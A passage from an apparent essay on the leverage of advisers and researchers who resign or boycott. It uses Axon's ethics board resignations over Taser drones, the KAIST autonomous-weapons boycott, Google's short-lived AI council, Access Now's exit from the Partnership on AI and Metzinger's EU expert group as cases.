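5. Arrange confirmation. A colleague may be willing to say publicly that the account is accurate, or a journalist may be able to check it against documents before it appears. She should let colleagues decide freely, since they may lose their jobs over it. She should also state her job, her length of service and her remaining shares herself. Critics will find them anyway, and Coxon's spent the first days arguing about his.

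## Leaving advisory boards and boycotting institutions

A company hires a safety researcher for her work, but it may invite an outside adviser largely for her reputation. The adviser might attend four meetings a year, while her photograph and title stay on the company's website all year. If she leaves, the company immediately loses most of what it gained from her, whereas an employee who resigns leaves behind code and test results that a new hire can continue.

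An adviser usually has no decision-making power, and a company may ignore even a unanimous board. She also gives up little money by leaving, so her resignation is weaker evidence of conviction than that of an employee who gives up unvested shares. She mainly loses access to information. The police technology company Axon told its ethics board about products it was still considering, which let members warn legislators and campaigners early.

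### What Axon's board won by staying

Axon, called Taser until 2017, sells stun guns and body cameras to police forces across the United States. It set up its AI ethics board in April 2018, with academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers as members. After a year of research, the board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, and was particularly worried about unequal performance across races and genders. According to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, the board asked Axon not to go ahead with developing face-matching products, and Axon agreed.

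The chief executive, Rick Smith, made a narrower promise in public. Complex quotes him as saying that Axon would not be "commercializing" face matching on its body cameras "at this time". That wording left Axon free to keep researching the technology and to start selling it whenever Smith chose.

The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists three other changes that members believed they had brought about. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, supported laws on licence plate readers and set up a panel of community leaders. These are the members' own claims, though Smith himself had linked the decision on face recognition to the board's advice.

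### Nine resignations in June 2022

The board spent more than a year on a proposal to attach Tasers to police drones. In May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial, in which police would have used the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. Members knew that Axon might ignore the vote, so they also worked out safeguards. According to the Policing Project, these included that Axon should never release a drone that fires autonomously and that police forces should get legislators' approval before using one.

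On May 24 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other public places, surrounded by live-streaming cameras. The board had never examined this use. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, said he had begged Smith to consult the members first, as their operating principles required.

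Nine of the twelve members resigned in a joint statement on June 6. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one person who had supported it also resigned. Members with different views on drones could still object that Axon had broken its promise to consult them.

Axon had paused the project the day before. According to a Reuters report published by Al Arabiya, *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022), one member was already describing a mass exodus when the company announced the pause. A formal vote and private pleading had failed, and the company gave way only once its advisers were leaving. Axon also faced public pressure. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was among the nine, thanked the people who had protested on social media.

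Smith conceded very little. *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (MPR News, 2022) reports that he promised to pause and consult further, and called it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. He set no conditions for restarting, so outsiders could not tell when the pause would end.

### What Axon has done since

By January 2023 the former members were complaining that Axon was promoting armed drones at its own conference. That July the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker that had developed a device to distract people with noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. Axon said in 2023 that it had not shipped any Taser drones and that the idea was still at an early stage.

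Axon has since moved much further into drones. Kyiv Post's *Axon Takes Strategic Stake in Ukrainian Drone Maker Buntar Aerospace* (2026) reports that Axon led a $10.4 million funding round for Buntar. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Axon announced it would invest $1.2 billion in the American drone maker Skydio and become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. Neither deal shows that Axon will arm police drones.

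A bill in Congress comes closer to the original dispute. The U.S. Congress' *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (2025) would have federal aviation officials test drones carrying nonlethal weapons for use against active shooters, and then start writing rules for approving them. The Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026), who sponsored a Senate version, gives a taser as an example of such a weapon. A lobbyist working from Axon's headquarters address lists the House bill among his subjects for 2025 in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026). The form does not state a position, but Axon would have little reason to follow the bill if it had given up on Taser drones.

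Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with two watch lists totaling 7,065 people. About 50 officers wore the cameras, but they did not learn of any matches, which trained staff reviewed later at the station. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, described the 2019 decision as "not yet" and wrote that laboratory research had continued. The continued research was consistent with his public promise, but not with the board's request that Axon stop developing the technology.

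The board's work still kept face recognition off Axon's body cameras for six years, during which the technology became more accurate. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Sentinel Colorado, that Axon should publish its evaluations so that others could see how much the technology had improved. If he had still chaired the board, he might have obtained them by asking. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* describes a fault that stopped the trial's face matching for a week, and a dispute over whether the police needed the privacy commissioner's approval.

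### The boycott of KAIST

Researchers can also boycott an institution without ever having sat on its board. In 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military uses of AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, began asking the university in early March what the centre would do, but got no answer for about a month.

On April 4 more than 50 researchers from universities around the world, including Geoffrey Hinton, announced a boycott of KAIST. They said they would not visit the university, host its visitors or contribute to its research until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control" (Crowder, 2018). They did not ask KAIST to close the centre or give up military research.

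KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost immediately that the university had no intention of developing such weapons, and repeated the signatories' phrase. Walsh at first said this left some questions unanswered, because he had heard the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects. By the following week the signatories had accepted KAIST's guarantees and called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*.

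The boycotters got everything they had asked for within days and gave up little. A research university depends on foreign collaborators for joint papers, visiting staff and much of its reputation, and Shin could meet the demand with a letter. The threat was also believable because researchers can easily keep declining invitations to Korea.

But outsiders can hardly check the assurance. The centre stayed open, and the published promises did not provide for inspections or reports. The Korea Times (2018) lists the centre's four main tasks as navigation for an unmanned submarine, a command system, a training system for aviation and a way to track objects. Software that steers a submarine or tracks an object could be used in a weapon or a survey vessel. KAIST could keep its promise while Hanwha put the same software into a weapon elsewhere. The phrase "meaningful human control" is also vague enough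 that it might cover a system that gives a soldier two seconds to approve each target. A researcher who suspected a breach would have to rely on published papers, product announcements or someone inside the centre.

The signatories could at least repeat the boycott if they learned of a breach. Axon's former advisers couldn't resign a second time.

### Google, the Partnership on AI and the EU's expert group

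On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on AI ethics. Four days later one member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined his seat, saying it was not the right forum for him. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Some also objected to a member who ran a drone company. On April 4 Google dissolved the council, which had never met.

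The protest showed how quickly an institution that exists mainly to lend credibility can collapse, but it did not bring Google better oversight. The employees had asked for one person's removal, and Acquisti had not asked for anything. Nobody with a seat on the council had told Google what powers it would need, so the company could end the embarrassment by dissolving it. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. An external council might have objected publicly, though Google could have overruled it.

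Access Now, a digital rights group, had much less effect when it left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Large technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and campaigners, and by 2020 it had about 100 member organisations. Access Now said it had found no sign that membership changed how the companies behaved. It also wanted a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, and the partnership was unlikely to support one because its members included the companies.

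The partnership regretted the departure and carried on. It still had dozens of other nonprofit members, so it could still describe itself as a meeting place for companies and their critics. Access Now had not made its membership depend on a particular change, so the partnership had no specific demand to meet. Leaving may nevertheless have been right. Access Now no longer lent its name to a process it thought useless, and eight months later it helped launch a call by more than 170 organisations for a ban on biometric surveillance in public places.

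The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger objected to how the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI wrote its ethics guidelines, but he stayed in the group. Before the guidelines were published on April 8, 2019, he and a colleague had drafted a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. He wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* that members from industry had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". He called the process ethics washing, the ethics equivalent of safety-washing, but he thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

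Because he stayed, Metzinger could describe the negotiations as a participant and still take part in the group's next report, which was published in June 2019 and recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals. The EU's AI Act has prohibited social scoring since February 2025, but many campaigners and members of the European Parliament had also wanted the ban, so how much he contributed to it is unknown. The Act exempts military AI, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons. A company's adviser may find Metzinger's approach harder to copy, because a company can often let an adviser's term expire without explanation, while a public body would have looked bad expelling a philosopher for criticising it.

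### Why some withdrawals worked

| Case | Who acted | What would have satisfied them | Result | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 2018 | More than 50 researchers | A promise about one kind of weapon | Promise given within days | Hardly |
| Google, 2019 | One invited member and over 2,000 employees | Removing one member, for the employees | No council | Yes |
| EU expert group, 2019 | One of 52 members, who stayed | Red lines in the guidelines | Guidelines without red lines; a later law banned social scoring | Yes |
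| Partnership on AI, 2020 | One of about 100 organisations | A broad change in how companies behaved | The partnership continued | Not applicable |
| Axon, 2022 | Nine of 12 members | Dropping the drone plan or consulting the board first | A pause with no stated end | Partly, since a product on sale would be visible |

Acting together made the biggest difference. When nine of twelve members resign, the company can't blame one difficult person, and the three who remain have to explain why they stayed. The number who leave matters less than their share of a group the institution needs. Access Now was well known, but the institution it left could easily do without it.

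The demands that institutions met quickly were also narrow, and meeting them only meant stopping work that had hardly begun. Axon had no finished product to give up, and KAIST had only just opened its centre. An AI company asked to stop training its main model would have to give up far more, and losing an advisory board would probably not be enough to make it comply.

How much an institution needs outside experts' support depends on what it uses that support for. KAIST needed working relations with foreign scientists. Google wanted respectable outsiders for a council that mainly gave advice. Axon's customers wanted its drones and cameras regardless of the ethics board's views, which may be why the company's pause didn't resolve the issue.

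None of these groups obtained a good way to verify what they had won. A better settlement with an AI company would name the event that ends a pause, such as an outside laboratory finding that a safeguard works, and would let someone without a contract from the company publish the result. Advisers can best ask for this while they are still deciding whether to leave, because the company then has a reason to agree.

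### Who takes the empty seat

People who oppose leaving argue that the company will fill the seat with someone more compliant. Axon's history supports this argument. In September 2022 it introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, led by an Axon executive vice president. The Markup found no public reports from the council or copy of its operating principles on Axon's website, and Axon declined to make members available for interviews. When Smith announced the Edmonton trial three years later, he cited the council's insights as evidence that the company was being careful.

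The old board's members said it had won about four changes in four years, or about one a year. If Axon had kept listening at that rate, the nine who resigned would have given up about one change within a year, which is as many as they gained by stopping the drone plan. This comparison is very rough because the changes differ in importance. The drone announcement also gave the nine good reason to think that Axon would stop listening, in which case resigning would give up few future changes.

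A pliant council may also give the company less credibility, at least with people who know why the previous one left. The nine who left published a report on the drone plan in January 2023 so that police forces and legislators could use what they had learned. But someone who comes across the new council years later is unlikely to know any of this. Former members can help by telling anyone the company invites next what happened to their advice, and anyone invited should ask them.

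The argument that members who resign will be replaced by more pliant ones is strongest when a board has real power. If members can block a release or publish findings that the company wants to keep private, resigning may hand that power to someone who won't use it. If they can only advise, a more pliant successor will change fewer decisions than the argument suggests, because the company could already ignore the original members.

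A researcher can reduce the problem by asking, before she accepts a seat, for written rules that let members publish their advice, require the company to reply within a fixed time, and give members a say in choosing their successors. Companies that signed the White House Accord are now hiring auditors and setting up oversight committees, and will probably want reputable people for them. Someone they approach should first find out whether the position comes with a vote. If it doesn't, her agreement to join may be her strongest source of influence, so she should settle the terms before she gives it.
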